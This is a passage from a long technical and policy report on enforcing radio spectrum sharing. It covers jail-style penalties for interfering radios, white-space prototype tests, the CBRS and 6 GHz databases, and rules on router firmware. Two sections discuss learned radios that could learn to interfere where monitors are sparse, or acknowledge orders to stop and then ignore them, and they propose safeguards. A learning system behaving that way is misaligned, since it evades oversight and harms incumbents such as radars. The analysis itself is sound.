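where J is now the average sentence, Pₜₓ,ₘᵢₙ is the smallest share of the time for which an incumbent must transmit to be sure of protection, and P_catch is the chance of catching a radio that interferes. Woyach writes the same condition as P_pen > 1 − Pₜₓ,ₘᵢₙ × P_catch × β, where P_pen is the chance that a jailed radio stays in jail for another slot, so that J = 1/(1 − P_pen).

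If the incumbent transmits a quarter of the time, the chance of being caught is 80 percent, and the home band is worth half as much as the incumbent's, the product is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the sentence must again exceed ten slots. The formula does not depend on how well the radio senses. Even a radio with a poor sensor does better staying in its home band than cheating, so the regulator can set the sentence at certification without examining the sensor.

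It does need to know how many bands the radio can enter, because a radio that cheats in ten incumbents' bands at once can gain ten times as much but serve only one sentence at a time. If the other values stayed the same, its sentence would have to exceed about 22 slots under the thesis's extended formula.

### Wrongful convictions and rarely active incumbents

The formula also omits the chance of wrongful conviction. In the model, trust depends on catching offenders, and punishing the innocent reduces only performance. A regulator could therefore start with crude methods. Woyach suggested that it might at first jail every radio in the area whenever it detected interference, then narrow the punishment as tracing improved.

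The harm done by wrongful convictions depends on which incumbents the regulator wants to protect. The table applies the thesis's formulas to an honest radio that shares with an incumbent transmitting a quarter of the time, with the same 80 percent chance of catching offenders and the same home band. The last two columns show the share of time the radio would spend in jail if the regulator wrongly convicted it in 10 percent or 1 percent of the slots in which the incumbent transmits.

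| Least active incumbent protected | Minimum average sentence | Time in jail at 10% | Time in jail at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmits 25% of the time | 10 slots | 20% | 2% |
| Transmits 5% of the time | 50 slots | 56% | 11% |
| Transmits 1% of the time | 250 slots | 86% | 38% |

At 86 percent, the honest radio would do better to leave the incumbent's band, so the incumbent would be safe but nobody would be sharing its spectrum.

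Bands where the incumbent rarely transmits look ideal for sharing but are the hardest to protect by punishment, because a radio that never listens seldom disturbs the incumbent. If the incumbent transmits 1 percent of the time, a cheating radio gets caught in fewer than one slot in a hundred, while an honest one has the overhead of sensing in every slot. Woyach suggested a "use it or lose it" rule, under which an incumbent would be guaranteed protection only if it transmitted for some minimum share of the time.

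That rule would be dangerous for the emergency services, which may leave a channel silent for days and then need it at once. Woyach proposed either a radio beacon that would send all secondary users to their home bands during an emergency, or a separate band for the emergency services. The beacon would need the reliable control that certification is supposed to provide, and hidden nodes would not hear it. A separate band is safer, but it would not be shared.

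### Jail instead of fines

Economists usually prefer fines to prison because a fine moves money to someone else, while prison wastes the prisoner's time and costs the state money. Woyach argued that this reasoning doesn't carry over to radios, because a jailed radio leaves its channel free for others and the equipment that enforces the sentence can be part of the radio. Fines would require a billing system and a permanent, secure link between each radio and someone's account.

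The right fine is also hard to calculate. A regulator can bound how much transmission time a radio gains by cheating, but the monetary value of that time depends on the customers, the company's prices and its competitors. If the regulator sets a very high fine to be safe, each wrongful conviction becomes very expensive. In a simplified model with no information about prices, Woyach found that the fine would have to be infinite. A jail could still deter cheating by taking away all the extra service that cheating provided. If wrongful convictions exposed honest users to a tenth of the penalty, the resulting loss in this model would be about 11 percent. Woyach advises caution with this result because it depends on how the model scales the penalty. With known prices, fines caused smaller losses than jail in some cases.

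The most persuasive argument for jail over fines is that a company may treat a fine as a price. Woyach cites parents who are fined for collecting their children late from day care and treat the fine as the price of another hour. A network operator with wealthy customers might likewise pay to interfere. That may be efficient if the incumbent's service is worth less, but it does not protect a radar. Jail takes away the better service that the operator would be paying for.

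But time in jail does not penalize every radio equally. For a battery-powered sensor, saving energy may matter more than sending data quickly, and a silent radio uses little energy. Woyach proposed making jailed radios burn energy as well. Another radio might send one urgent message a day, cheat to get it through, and serve its sentence while it had nothing to send. Woyach did not resolve this case, but suggested starting the sentence only when the radio next had something to transmit.

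### Harm before punishment

Penalties cannot undo the interference that triggers them. A database could jail the network behind the building only after some households had lost their picture. Woyach replied that some interference is unavoidable when services share a band, and that regulators already decide how much to accept when they set separation distances. The regulator would set that level openly, and jail sentences would have to be long enough to drive out radios that exceeded it, even if they did so by accident. The network behind the building would then be jailed repeatedly until its operator moved it or kept it in its home band.

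This is a reasonable answer for television, where a failure spoils a programme. It is much weaker for a safety service, because the model compares long-run averages and one badly timed failure can matter more than the average. Chapin and Lehr's requirement of thorough testing for life-critical services should therefore apply to jails as well as leases.

### Finding the right radio

In San Juan, government engineers needed two weeks to trace the interference. A spectrum jail would have to do this automatically and within a few time slots. Woyach's thesis shows how accurate a tracing system would need to be and mentions several possible methods, but it does not design one. Each radio could switch on and off in its own pattern, which investigators could look for in the interference. Investigators could also recognise small differences between transmitters or a hidden mark in the signal. Or radios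 could keep records that proved they were not responsible.

Jailing every radio in the area would avoid the need to identify individual radios, but it could make staying in the home band, the lawful choice, less attractive. The basic model assumes that a radio that stays there is never jailed. With the values used above, deterrence becomes impossible if the regulator mistakenly jails such a radio in more than about one slot in 15. The regulator would therefore need at least to distinguish radios that were sharing an incumbent's band from those that were not.

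Tracing is even harder when many radios exceed an incumbent's interference budget only in combination. Woyach offered a first, simplified model of this case, in which all the radios belong to one network and share the punishment. In that model, if the radios have more to send than the permitted interference allows, their queues grow without limit and no punishment will make them follow the rules unless they have enough home spectrum to carry the excess.

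Incumbents could report interference themselves, since they notice it first. But an incumbent that doesn't want to share has a reason to report interference that never happened. Woyach proposed charging for each report, perhaps with a short jail sentence for the incumbent. The charge must be low enough for real victims to pay and high enough to discourage false reports. In the thesis, Woyach found no single charge that would prevent false reports in every case.

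### Radios that learn from being caught

The jail sentence deters a radio only if the radio or its designer takes it into account. A designer can calculate that cheating would leave the radio worse off and program it not to cheat. A learning radio that starts without this knowledge may have to interfere and go to jail before its behaviour changes.

In the example with an 80 percent chance of being caught, a radio that always transmits disturbs the incumbent 1.25 times on average before its first sentence. One radio does little harm this way, but 100,000 radios learning separately would cause 125,000 disturbances by the time each had received one sentence. A radio may also learn little from one sentence, because it has to estimate how often punishment follows. If the incumbent transmits only 1 percent of the time, a radio can cheat for 125 slots on average before its first sentence, and its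 training will have rewarded nearly all of them. Makers could reduce the harm by training radios in simulation or sharing what earlier units had learned, but the simulation would have to represent the regulator's tracing system accurately.

Woyach expected radios to learn how active an incumbent was, and saw this as a partial solution for services that are silent for long periods and then transmit constantly. Once such a service started transmitting, radios would soon learn that cheating no longer benefited them and leave the channel. This works only for services that can wait a few seconds or minutes for the channel to clear, and Woyach recommended other protection for the rest.

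A learning radio might also learn where it is unlikely to be caught. Training that penalises jail rewards the radio equally for avoiding interference and for interfering where the regulator has no monitors. The model assumes that the chance of being caught is fixed and that the regulator knows it when setting the sentence. If a radio learned to transmit only where that chance was 8 percent instead of 80, the ten-slot sentence would no longer deter it, and the regulator would need a sentence of more than 100 slots.

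## From sensing to central databases, 2007–2026

Detectors, policy gates and penalties leave the choice of channel to the radio. In several bands, the FCC gave that choice to central spectrum databases, so the radio only has to report its location correctly and follow the database's instructions. One reason for the change was a series of tests in 2007 and 2008, in which prototypes that looked for free television channels performed much worse in the field than in the lab.

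### Television white-space prototypes

White spaces are television channels that stations leave unused in a given area. In December 2006 the FCC invited makers to submit prototypes that could find them, and it received two designs. Jones and Phillips (2007), in *Initial Evaluation of the Performance of Prototype TV-Band White Space Devices*, labeled the designs A and B. TV Technology's *FCC Defends White Space Tests* named the makers as Microsoft and Philips.

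The FCC was considering a rule that devices must detect digital broadcasts as weak as −116 dBm. Prototype A detected them reliably only at −95 dBm or above, a signal more than a hundred times stronger. Engineers also tested it in several rooms at each of four sites where people received digital television through an antenna. On average, the prototype reported a channel as free 58 percent of the time when it carried a digital broadcast that the household's set could show, and 19 percent of the time for analogue broadcasts. Prototype B detected digital signals at −115 dBm on the bench, but its maker said it was unsuitable for field tests.

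The FCC tried again in 2008 with five prototypes. *Evaluation of the Performance of Prototype TV-Band White Space Devices* (Jones, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) describes tests of four of them at nine sites in Maryland and Washington, DC. The fifth, Microsoft's, had broken down in the laboratory. Motorola's prototype could also look up its location in a database of television stations. The table gives the percentage of correct results. "Occupied" means that the site lay inside a station's official service area and a television set could show the picture. "Free" means that neither was true.

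| Device | Occupied, digital | Occupied, analogue | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptrum, sensing | 91 | 89 | 75 |
| I2R, sensing | 94 | 25 | 81 |
| Motorola, sensing | 90 | not tested | 64 |
| Philips, sensing | 100 | 100 | 15 |
| Motorola, with database | 100 | 100 | 71 |

Philips's device found every occupied channel because it reported nearly all channels as occupied. At five of the sites, the engineers added a 6 or 10 dB attenuator to make it less sensitive. It still found every channel counted as occupied in the table and now identified 48 percent of the free ones. But it missed some stations that were viewable outside their service areas, and it detected 73 percent of the digital stations that were in range but too weak to view, down from 92 percent. A household with a better antenna might have been watching those stations.

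In laboratory tests, every device detected a clean digital signal at −116 dBm or weaker. A moderate or strong broadcast on an adjacent channel reduced this sensitivity, in some devices by 60 to 70 dB. Adjacent channels are often in use near cities, but a certification test that used one signal at a time would not have revealed the problem.

The engineers also compared a rooftop television antenna with one near the ground and found that received signal levels differed by up to 34 dB. A broadcast that reaches the roof at −84 dBm, which the report classed as very weak, could therefore reach a device in the living room at −118 dBm. Even a device that met the proposed −116 dBm threshold might classify the channel as free and transmit. In one trial, Adaptrum's prototype interfered with a television up to 360 metres away while transmitting at only 5 milliwatts.

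Jones and colleagues judged Motorola's database mode the best overall. Its perfect scores should be discounted somewhat, because the testers used official service areas to decide which channels counted as occupied, and the database evidently did the same. When a television outside a station's service area could still show its picture, the device reported the channel as occupied in half of the digital scans and a quarter of the analogue ones. It therefore protected the viewers the regulator had decided to protect, but did not reliably protect others who could receive the station.

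The database was also no help with wireless microphones, which theatres and sports grounds use on empty television channels without a fixed schedule. Sensing did little better at two venues, where Philips's device reported the microphones' channels as occupied whether or not the microphones were on, and I2R's reported several as free while the microphones were transmitting.

### Sensing becomes optional

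In November 2008 the FCC allowed white-space devices that used both a database and sensing. Makers could also seek approval for devices that relied on sensing alone, but they had to submit them for laboratory and field tests that the public could observe, and the devices could transmit no more than 50 milliwatts. No sensing-only device appears to have won approval.

In September 2010 the FCC dropped the sensing requirement for devices that could determine their location and consult a database. To protect wireless microphones, it reserved channels for them and let the organisers of large events register in the database. Laboratories could now test whether a device obeyed the database, which is far simpler than testing whether it could detect a faint broadcast next to a strong one.

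NTIA meanwhile tested sensing again, in bands that government agencies use for two-way radios. These bands looked promising for sharing because, as Drocella reported in *Spectrum Sharing Innovation Test-Bed Pilot Program*, a typical channel in Washington carried traffic for only two or three minutes in the busiest hour. But agencies need that idle time, because a police officer in an emergency can't wait for a channel.

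NTIA chose six participants from eleven applicants. It planned to test their radios in the laboratory, then let them listen to real traffic outdoors, and finally let them transmit. Laboratory tests began in March 2009, and NTIA expected to finish them in 2011. NTIA's *The Spectrum Sharing Innovation Test-Bed Pilot Program Fiscal Year 2012 Progress Report* (2013) describes how far the programme had got by the end of September 2012:

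- Two participants' radios had completed the laboratory tests, and one of them was about 70 percent of the way through the listening phase.
- A third participant's radios had gone back twice for repairs to their software.
- A fourth participant had decided to supply a sensor instead of a radio.
- Two participants had withdrawn, one of them because of technical problems.

No radio had reached the transmitting phase. The radios were prototypes, and some of the faults were in their control computers, so the delays are weak evidence of how well finished products could sense. The delays do show how much work it takes to certify sensing when every maker does it differently. NTIA also acknowledged that its tests covered only one radio or one pair at a time. It could assess the combined interference from many radios only by computer simulation.

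### Three tiers at 3.5 GHz

A central database can run that simulation before it lets each radio transmit. The FCC built this into the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, which it created in 2015 in the 3550–3700 MHz band. Navy radars and some satellite ground stations also use the band.

eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* sets out three tiers of users. The incumbents come first. Priority Access licensees come second, each with a 10 MHz channel in one county, and there are at most seven such channels in a county. Everyone else may use whatever is left, without buying a licence or expecting protection from one another. By January 2023 the databases were tracking 287,033 active stations, more than 70 percent of them in rural areas, according to NTIA data in Community Networks' *CBRS Spectrum*.

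These stations are fixed transmitters, similar to small mobile-phone masts, that serve phones and modems nearby. The less powerful kind may use up to one watt in 10 MHz and the more powerful kind about 50 watts. Each goes through the same steps:

1. **Registration.** The station sends a database its location, antenna height, power class, serial number and FCC identification number. The location must be accurate to 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically. A professional must install the more powerful stations, which also report where their antennas point.
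2. **Grant.** The database checks that the FCC has certified the model. It then assigns a channel and a maximum power, taking account of incumbents and other stations in the area.
3. **Heartbeat.** The station checks in regularly, and each reply from the database extends its permission for a short time.
4. **Order to vacate.** When the database tells a station to stop, change channel or reduce power, the station has 60 seconds to comply. Its phones and modems have 10 seconds from the time it tells them.

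With the heartbeat, a station's permission to transmit under a grant lasts only minutes unless it is renewed. The federal rules set no heartbeat interval. Under the industry's technical standard, each reply can extend permission by at most 240 seconds, and a station must stop transmitting within 60 seconds after its permission expires.

The database also enforces an interference budget, which neither a bench test nor a policy gate inside one radio could do. At a protected satellite ground station, the combined power from all stations on the same channel within 150 km must stay below −129 dBm per megahertz. The ground station in the earlier example has noise of about −117 dBm per megahertz, so this limit would allow interference equal to about 6 percent of its noise. If a new station would push the total over the limit, the database can refuse it or reduce a station's power.

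### A radar arrives

Fixed ground stations can register, but warships move, and the Navy does not want to publish their positions. Private companies therefore run sensors along the coast that detect radars and alert the databases. According to an FCC order reproduced by Justia (2016), the sensors open up more spectrum in coastal areas than permanent exclusion zones would. The 3.5 GHz band thus still uses sensing, but in a few professional installations instead of hundreds of thousands of customers' radios.

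Once a sensor reports a radar, the database has 300 seconds to confirm that the affected stations have stopped or moved to another channel. An older version of the rule, in a copy of the Code of Federal Regulations, allowed only 60 seconds. A station has 60 seconds to comply, so if it took all of them, the older rule would have left the database no time to confirm the change.

The rules require a sensor to detect radars "accurately" by approved methods, but they don't specify a detection probability. NTIA's laboratory tests required a sensor to detect a radar signal of −89 dBm per megahertz within 60 seconds, 99 percent of the time.

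Suppose a ship off the coast switches on its radar, and the sensor takes the full minute to recognise it.

| Time after the radar starts | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–60 s | The sensor detects the radar and alerts the database |
| 60 s | The 300-second limit begins, and the database stops renewing permissions that conflict with the radar |
| 60–300 s | Stations check in, learn that they must stop or move, and have 60 seconds to do so |
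| 300 s | Permission expires for a station that renewed just before the alert and then lost its internet connection |
| 360 s | That station must be silent, and the database must have confirmed that the channel is clear |

The radar may therefore suffer interference for up to six minutes, in which time a ship travelling at 30 knots covers about 5.6 km. That delay may be acceptable if the ship approaches from beyond the horizon with its radar on, because the sensors can detect the radar before the ship comes close. They get no such early warning if the ship first switches on its radar near the shore. DFS gives a Wi-Fi network 10 seconds to leave the channel after it detects a radar.

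### Approving the databases and sensors

The stations still need ordinary certification. Their makers must also describe how they keep out unauthorised software and name at least one approved database that the stations will use. The laboratory doesn't need to assess channel selection, because the stations don't choose their own channels.

The databases and sensors need separate approval from the FCC. Engineers tested the first databases using procedures from the Wireless Innovation Forum, an industry body. A test program simulated many stations and incumbents, and the engineers compared each database's decisions with those of a reference program. After the laboratory tests, each operator had to serve real customers for at least 30 days and report the results. The FCC fully approved the first four operators in January 2020.

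This test is much more thorough than any a radio can undergo on a bench. Testers can simulate a coastline with thousands of stations, add a radar, and see whether the database stops the right stations from transmitting. They can repeat the test after a software update. But they check only whether the database applies the agreed model correctly. If the model predicts too much signal loss over water, the database and the reference program will produce the same wrong answer.

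To test the sensors, NTIA's laboratory in Boulder played simulated radar signals and counted the detections, much as it had for DFS. The method again depends on simulating the right radars. The rules also forbid sensors to store information that would reveal ships' movements, which protects military secrets but leaves investigators with little evidence of how often a sensor misses a real radar.

A sensor's detector may itself be trained. In 2019 researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared thirteen ways of detecting one type of naval air-traffic radar, using more than 14,000 recordings from the band. The machine-learning methods clearly beat the classical ones, and a small three-layer neural network gave the best balance of accuracy and computing effort. A laboratory can test such a network like any other detector if its maker has stopped training it. The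 comparison gives little evidence of how the network would respond to a radar missing from the recordings.

### Microwave links at 6 GHz

The FCC chose a simpler kind of database when it opened the 6 GHz band to Wi-Fi in 2020. The main incumbents there are microwave links, which carry data between fixed dishes for companies such as electricity suppliers. The links' licences give the dishes' locations, so the system needs no sensors. An outdoor access point transmitting at up to four watts reports its position to an automated frequency coordination service, which calculates the channels and power levels that would protect nearby links.

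The access point checks with the service again once a day. If it can't reach the service, it may keep transmitting until the end of the following day. A 3.5 GHz station that lost contact would have to stop transmitting within five minutes. The difference is reasonable, since companies plan new microwave links long before turning them on, while a radar can appear at any time.

The 6 GHz service also calculates less than a 3.5 GHz database, which adds up the interference from multiple devices. It checks that each access point's interference is at least 6 dB below the noise in a link's receiver, or at most a quarter of the noise power, but the FCC did not require it to check their combined interference. Four access points at the limit on one channel would together match the noise. The FCC considered this unlikely, and it may be right, because a narrow dish picks up little from most directions.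 But the FCC's view still depends on a prediction about how crowded the channel will be.

In January 2026 the FCC added another category at 6 GHz, "geofenced variable power" devices. NAPCO's *FCC Issues Fourth Report and Order and Third Further Notice* explains that these may operate outdoors at higher power than the low-power devices already allowed. A geofence is a boundary on a map that the device must not cross while transmitting on certain channels, so protection again depends on the device determining its location.

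### Seventy-two million people

The clearest evidence from operation shows that the 3.5 GHz databases at first restricted transmissions more than was necessary to protect radars. In June 2024 the government changed the model the databases use to add up interference to radars. NTIA (2024) estimated that the change would give about 72 million more people uninterrupted access to the band. Until then, stations serving those people might have had to stop transmitting whenever a radar was active.

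New America's *CBRS 2.0 FAQ* lists three changes. The new model counts the signal lost to buildings and trees, makes less pessimistic assumptions about how signals vary over time, and uses a station's typical activity instead of assuming that every station always transmits at full power. If stations transmit a quarter of the time, for example, the last change alone lowers the predicted average by 6 dB, and the database can allow four times as many stations.

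The Navy and NTIA took part in the work and accepted the result, which suggests that the old margin was larger than the radars needed. The new margin leaves less room for error. Averages are reliable for a large number of independent stations, but less so on an evening when everyone is online at once. Because all the databases share the model, an error in it would affect every station in the same direction instead of averaging out.

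The update also shows how a central system can handle change. The operators had to demonstrate to the FCC, NTIA and the Defense Department that their software applied the new model correctly, starting with a self-test, but no one had to modify the hundreds of thousands of stations. By contrast, when Wi-Fi makers had to correct faulty radar detection, the fix reached only devices whose owners installed it.

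### Storms and suspended fail-safes

A system that stops transmitting when it loses contact will sometimes do so when people need it. If a coastal sensor cannot tell whether a radar is active, the database must treat the radar as active. In a hurricane, this could shut down working stations that people need for emergency information.

The FCC has therefore suspended the fail-safe repeatedly. In April 2026, it did so for about 2,000 stations around Guam because of a typhoon (*Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver*, 2026). In July, it issued another order with the same title because of a tropical storm on the Gulf coast, where the company Federated Wireless expected that power failures could cut off about 60,000 stations and millions of customers. That order cites 16 earlier waivers since September 2022.

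During such a waiver, the database may treat the area as free of radars while the sensors have no power or connection. As a substitute protection, the FCC required Federated to clear the band immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the military asked. This is sensible for a few days, but it means the incumbent has to ask for protection, which the sensors were supposed to make unnecessary. Sixteen precedents also suggest that the original rule did not adequately account for an ordinary coastal hazard. Backup power and a second connection for the sensors would reduce the need for waivers.

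Stations also depend on the companies that run the databases. Google will stop running its database in June 2027, as Neenan (2026) reported in *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says*. The rules require a departing operator to transfer its records to another operator, but Google's customers still have to move their stations before the shutdown, because a station without a database may not transmit.

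### False locations

The database's calculations depend on receiving accurate device locations. In 2015 the National Association of Broadcasters complained to the FCC that the television databases contained plainly false entries, including invented names and impossible addresses. Installers had entered the locations of fixed devices by hand. The FCC later required fixed devices to determine their own locations.

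At 3.5 GHz, a professional installer may still supply the location. The rules require the database to authenticate it but do not specify how. A 50-metre error makes little difference to a satellite dish 75 km away. If someone registers a station at that distance but installs it 7.5 km from the dish, the dish receives at least 100 times the power the database calculated (20 dB more). Moving a station from a basement to a roof can matter nearly as much, which is why the rules also require the antenna height and whether a low-power station is indoors.

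A false location defeats the database much as a false sensor reading defeats a policy gate, but a central system has a better chance of detecting it. The system can order stations to report the signals they receive from their neighbours, and a station whose signal is strong 70 km from its registered address would stand out. The rules let the databases collect these reports but don't require them to check for false locations.

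### Rule changes and AI tools

In August 2024 the FCC proposed further changes to the 3.5 GHz rules in *Promoting Investment in the 3550–3700 MHz Band* (2024). According to the National Law Review, it asked whether to make more use of an online portal through which federal users reserve spectrum in advance. Reservations avoid missed detections and false alarms, but they require the military to disclose where it will operate, so they suit a training range better than a warship on patrol. The FCC also asked about its procedures for sensors and about allowing stations offshore.

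Neenan (2026), in *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*, reported fears among the band's users that higher power limits or an auction would disrupt existing networks. Higher power would not necessarily endanger the radars, since the databases would account for it when calculating interference, but it would use up the interference budget faster and leave less for other users.

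Operators have also begun to add AI. In June 2026 Federated Wireless announced Spectrum AI, which Telecompaper's *Federated Wireless taps physical AI to maximise CBRS spectrum efficiencies* describes as a model that helps allocate capacity. The model gives customers more detail about how signals travel, where interference occurs and which channels are in use, so they can configure their networks better.

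That description does not suggest that the model decides when to clear a channel for a radar, and the rules would make this difficult. All databases must calculate the protected areas of Priority Access licensees in the same way. They also share the government's model for radars, and operators had to prove that they had implemented its 2024 version correctly. A model that one company trained on its own data would produce results that differ from its competitors'. Such a model can safely recommend a channel from those that the fixed calculation permits. DARPA's engineers gave the same job to the uncertified strategy reasoner.

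If a learned model estimated signal loss more accurately than the official one, operators would have a good argument for using it in the protected calculation too, where it could free more spectrum. Regulators would then have to certify a learned function at the centre of the system, and an error in it would affect every station the database controls.

### Stations that do not obey

Central control removes the hidden-node problem for incumbents recorded in the database. It works by moving the difficult decisions about spectrum use to a central system, where engineers can inspect and correct them. The station keeps only a few duties, but the system fails if the station does not perform them.

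When a database confirms that a channel is clear, it normally relies on the stations' own messages. A station with altered software could acknowledge an order to stop transmitting and then ignore it. A radio that learned to maximise its traffic could do the same if its training could change the code that handles these orders. The designer can prevent this by putting that code in a small fixed component that controls the transmitter, as Chapin and Lehr proposed for leases. The 3.5 GHz rules require protection against changes by "unauthorized parties" and leave the design to the maker. They therefore do not protect against a maker's own faulty update, and they work against owners only while owners cannot replace the station's software.

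## Laws on software changes after sale, 2014–2026

Since 2014, the FCC has required makers of 5 GHz Wi-Fi equipment to keep out unauthorised software, a rule it tightened after interference to airport weather radars. The European Union wrote a comparable duty into law the same year, but left the European Commission to decide which products it would cover. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to apply it to any. Both sets of rules were meant mainly to prevent someone from loading the wrong program into a radio, and they are poorly suited to a radio whose behaviour changes through training.

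### The FCC's 2014 security rule

According to the FCC's *Revision of Part 15 of the Commission's Rules* (2014), most of the transmitters that had interfered with the weather radars were certified only for a neighbouring band, around 5.8 GHz. Their circuits could tune from the 4 GHz bands to almost 6 GHz, and only software kept them in their approved band. In most cases where investigators found a specific cause, users or other outsiders had changed the software settings to reach the radars' frequencies. The FCC had traced no case to certified equipment that was working properly.

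That last statement is hard to reconcile with NTIA's measurements, in which certified models failed to detect copies of the radar's own pulses, unless a device that misses a radar doesn't count as operating properly. This matters because a lock can stop an owner from turning off radar detection, but it can't fix a detector that doesn't recognise the radar.

The FCC's 2005 security rules covered only radios that makers certified as software-defined, which left out most Wi-Fi equipment. The 2014 order required makers of all unlicensed 5 GHz devices of this kind to prevent unauthorised software changes, including any that would disable radar detection. Makers could again choose the method, but had to describe it when they applied for certification. The IEEE's Wi-Fi standards committee wanted the rule to cover only access points and other controlling devices. The FCC also included client devices,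 because an owner might reprogram one to act as an access point.

The FCC considered two further safeguards. Cisco proposed that an access point stop using the radar bands if anyone but its maker replaced the software, while the broadcasters' association wanted modified equipment to stop working altogether. Ericsson objected that this would be too complex, and the FCC decided it would add cost for doubtful benefit.

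The other proposal was for each device to transmit identifying information. The FCC acknowledged that this would help investigators find sources of interference faster, but decided against it because its priority was to prevent interference. An identifier would have helped with faults that locks can't prevent, such as a bad update from the manufacturer.

The rule also took years to reach equipment in use. The FCC exempted already installed devices for the rest of their working lives. Older models still on sale had until June 2, 2016, according to FCC guidance reproduced in the forum thread *New ruling by FCC limits modification*. After that date, makers could not market those models or make permissive changes to them unless the models met the new requirements.

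### The dispute over router firmware

A Wi-Fi router runs a general operating system, which handles tasks such as routing and security, and lower-level firmware that controls the radio. Some owners replace the maker's operating system with free software such as DD-WRT. In March 2015, the FCC issued guidance on the new security rule. According to the prpl Foundation (2015), an open-source industry group, the guidance asked applicants to describe how they protected a device from "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". FCC officials denied that this was a ban, but makers could most easily answer the question by locking the whole router.

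The FCC was also proposing to extend the security requirements to more kinds of radio. CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) reports that the proposal drew thousands of comments, many about whether makers would have to block all upgrades and outside improvements. Julius Knapp, head of the FCC's engineering office, replied that the agency did not intend to encourage this. In November 2015 the FCC clarified that it was not trying to ban open-source software from routers, but by then TP-Link, a large router maker, had begun locking its products.

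The argument for locking radio software is that one owner's changes can harm people who have no say in them. A single router with radar detection turned off can disturb an airport's weather radar. The IEEE committee told the FCC that a stricter security requirement would have prevented most of the interference cases resolved by then. An association of wireless internet providers, whose members had operated some of the equipment involved, said manufacturers could add the protection with little technical difficulty.

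The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued for letting users install their own router software (EFF, 2016). Manufacturers often neglect router software after the sale, leaving known security holes open, while many open-source projects regularly publish fixes. TP-Link had recently let the registration lapse on a web address that customers used to configure their devices, so an attacker could have taken over the address and used it against them. User-installed software also lets people extend their home networks or build community networks in which routers pass traffic to one another.

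The two aims conflict less if the maker locks only the part that controls the radio. The owner can then replace the operating system, while a fixed component still blocks forbidden frequencies and powers, as a policy gate does. EFF objected that owners never fully control such a router, because its radio firmware stays closed. Still, this arrangement protects the incumbent nearly as well as locking everything. It works best for simple limits on frequency and power. Radar detection is harder to lock, because engineers may need to correct it when they learn of a radar it misses.

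A lock's effectiveness also depends on its design, which the FCC judges mainly from the maker's description. In one certification filing, the maker answered a question about third-party functions by saying that its equipment refuses an upgrade if the model information in the new firmware differs from that in the old. This check prevents an owner from loading another model's firmware by mistake, but modified firmware could pass it by carrying the same model information.

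### The TP-Link settlement

Makers often sell the same router worldwide and use a country setting to select the permitted channels and power levels. TP-Link had sold routers in the United States that let users change this setting and exceed American power limits, and in August 2016 it agreed to pay $200,000 to settle an FCC investigation. According to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*, TP-Link violated Section 15.15(b) of the FCC's rules, and the violation involved certain restricted Wi-Fi channels. EFF placed those channels in the 2.4 GHz band, but CommLawBlog placed them in the 5 GHz band. If EFF is right, the violation was outside the band covered by the 2014 security rule.

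TP-Link had corrected the problem by blocking all outside software, which the FCC thought went too far. Under the settlement, the company had to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could install other firmware. Next TV's *FCC Settles WiFi Router Power Investigation* quotes the FCC's position that makers must protect the radio's settings but "users are otherwise free to customize their routers".

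CommLawBlog found this part of the settlement puzzling because no FCC rule required a router to accept outside software. The settlement bound only TP-Link, so other makers could still block all outside software. TP-Link's own terms required outside developers to show that their software would not give access to frequency or power controls. This put the burden of proof on volunteers, who may not be able to see how the closed radio firmware works.

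TP-Link had published corrected firmware in late 2015 and encouraged customers to install it. Like the radar-detection fixes, it reached only the routers whose owners installed it.

### The European declaration

In Europe, makers usually approve their own radios. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/53/EU* (2014), known as the Radio Equipment Directive, covers nearly all radio products except those used exclusively for defence, policing and similar state activities. Article 3(2) requires makers to build radios that use spectrum effectively and support its efficient use "in order to avoid harmful interference". The maker assesses the model against this and other requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

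European standards bodies write the tests for meeting the general duty. If a maker follows the relevant harmonised standard, meaning one the Commission has officially listed, its product is presumed to comply. For 5 GHz Wi-Fi, that standard is EN 301 893, which includes radar-detection tests. A maker that departs from the standard needs an independent assessor, called a notified body, to examine the product's use of spectrum.

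According to a European Commission background note for a public consultation, the maker's file must also list the software or firmware versions that affect compliance. The declaration describes any software that the radio needs to work as intended. A regulator can therefore check which version the maker assessed, even if nobody outside the company has tested it.

It is unclear how well these declarations work. National authorities made 11,491 inspections in 2022 and found non-compliance in about 60 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the operation of Radio Equipment Directive 2014/53/EU* (2024). Most authorities concentrate on products they already suspect, so the rate among all products is probably lower. But some experts the Commission surveyed complained that compliance depended too much on makers' integrity.

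The same report describes interference from 5 GHz networks to European weather radars as a long-standing problem. The Commission considered EN 301 893 adequate "when properly used", a qualification much like the FCC's. A Commission research centre studied other remedies and found that none would solve the problem completely.

### Articles 3(3)(i) and 4

Two further articles deal with new software. Article 3(3)(i) would require a radio to accept software only after someone had demonstrated that the radio and the software comply in combination. Article 4 would require the makers of both to send the authorities a statement identifying each combination they had assessed, and to keep that statement up to date.

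Neither applies to any product until the Commission adopts a delegated act, a further law that names the categories covered. The Commission has done this for neighbouring provisions on network security, privacy and fraud, which took effect in August 2025. It will repeal that delegated act in December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, a broader cybersecurity law, takes over. The neighbouring provisions can make tampering harder, but they do not cover whether an update makes a radio interfere with a radar.

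Articles 3(3)(i) and 4 have progressed more slowly. The Commission spent two years discussing them with an expert group, then held a public consultation and commissioned a cost-benefit study, *Impact assessment supporting study relating to reconfigurable radio systems*, published in 2021. Free-software advocates opposed Article 3(3)(i) from early on. Mehl warned in *Protect freedom on radio devices* that the provision would stop people from installing an alternative system on a router or phone unless the maker had certified it.

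The Commission tried again in April 2025 with *Activation of EU rules on radio equipment for reconfigurable radio systems*, a call for evidence that envisaged a delegated act by mid-2026. It was considering whether to do nothing, issue guidance, or apply one or both articles. Three of the replies opposed new obligations for different reasons:

- In *On the Call for Evidence* (2025), the German digital-industry association Bitkom argued that Article 3(2) already obliges makers to keep updates compliant, and that most makers do so. It asked the Commission to show how many products had broken the rules because of new software.
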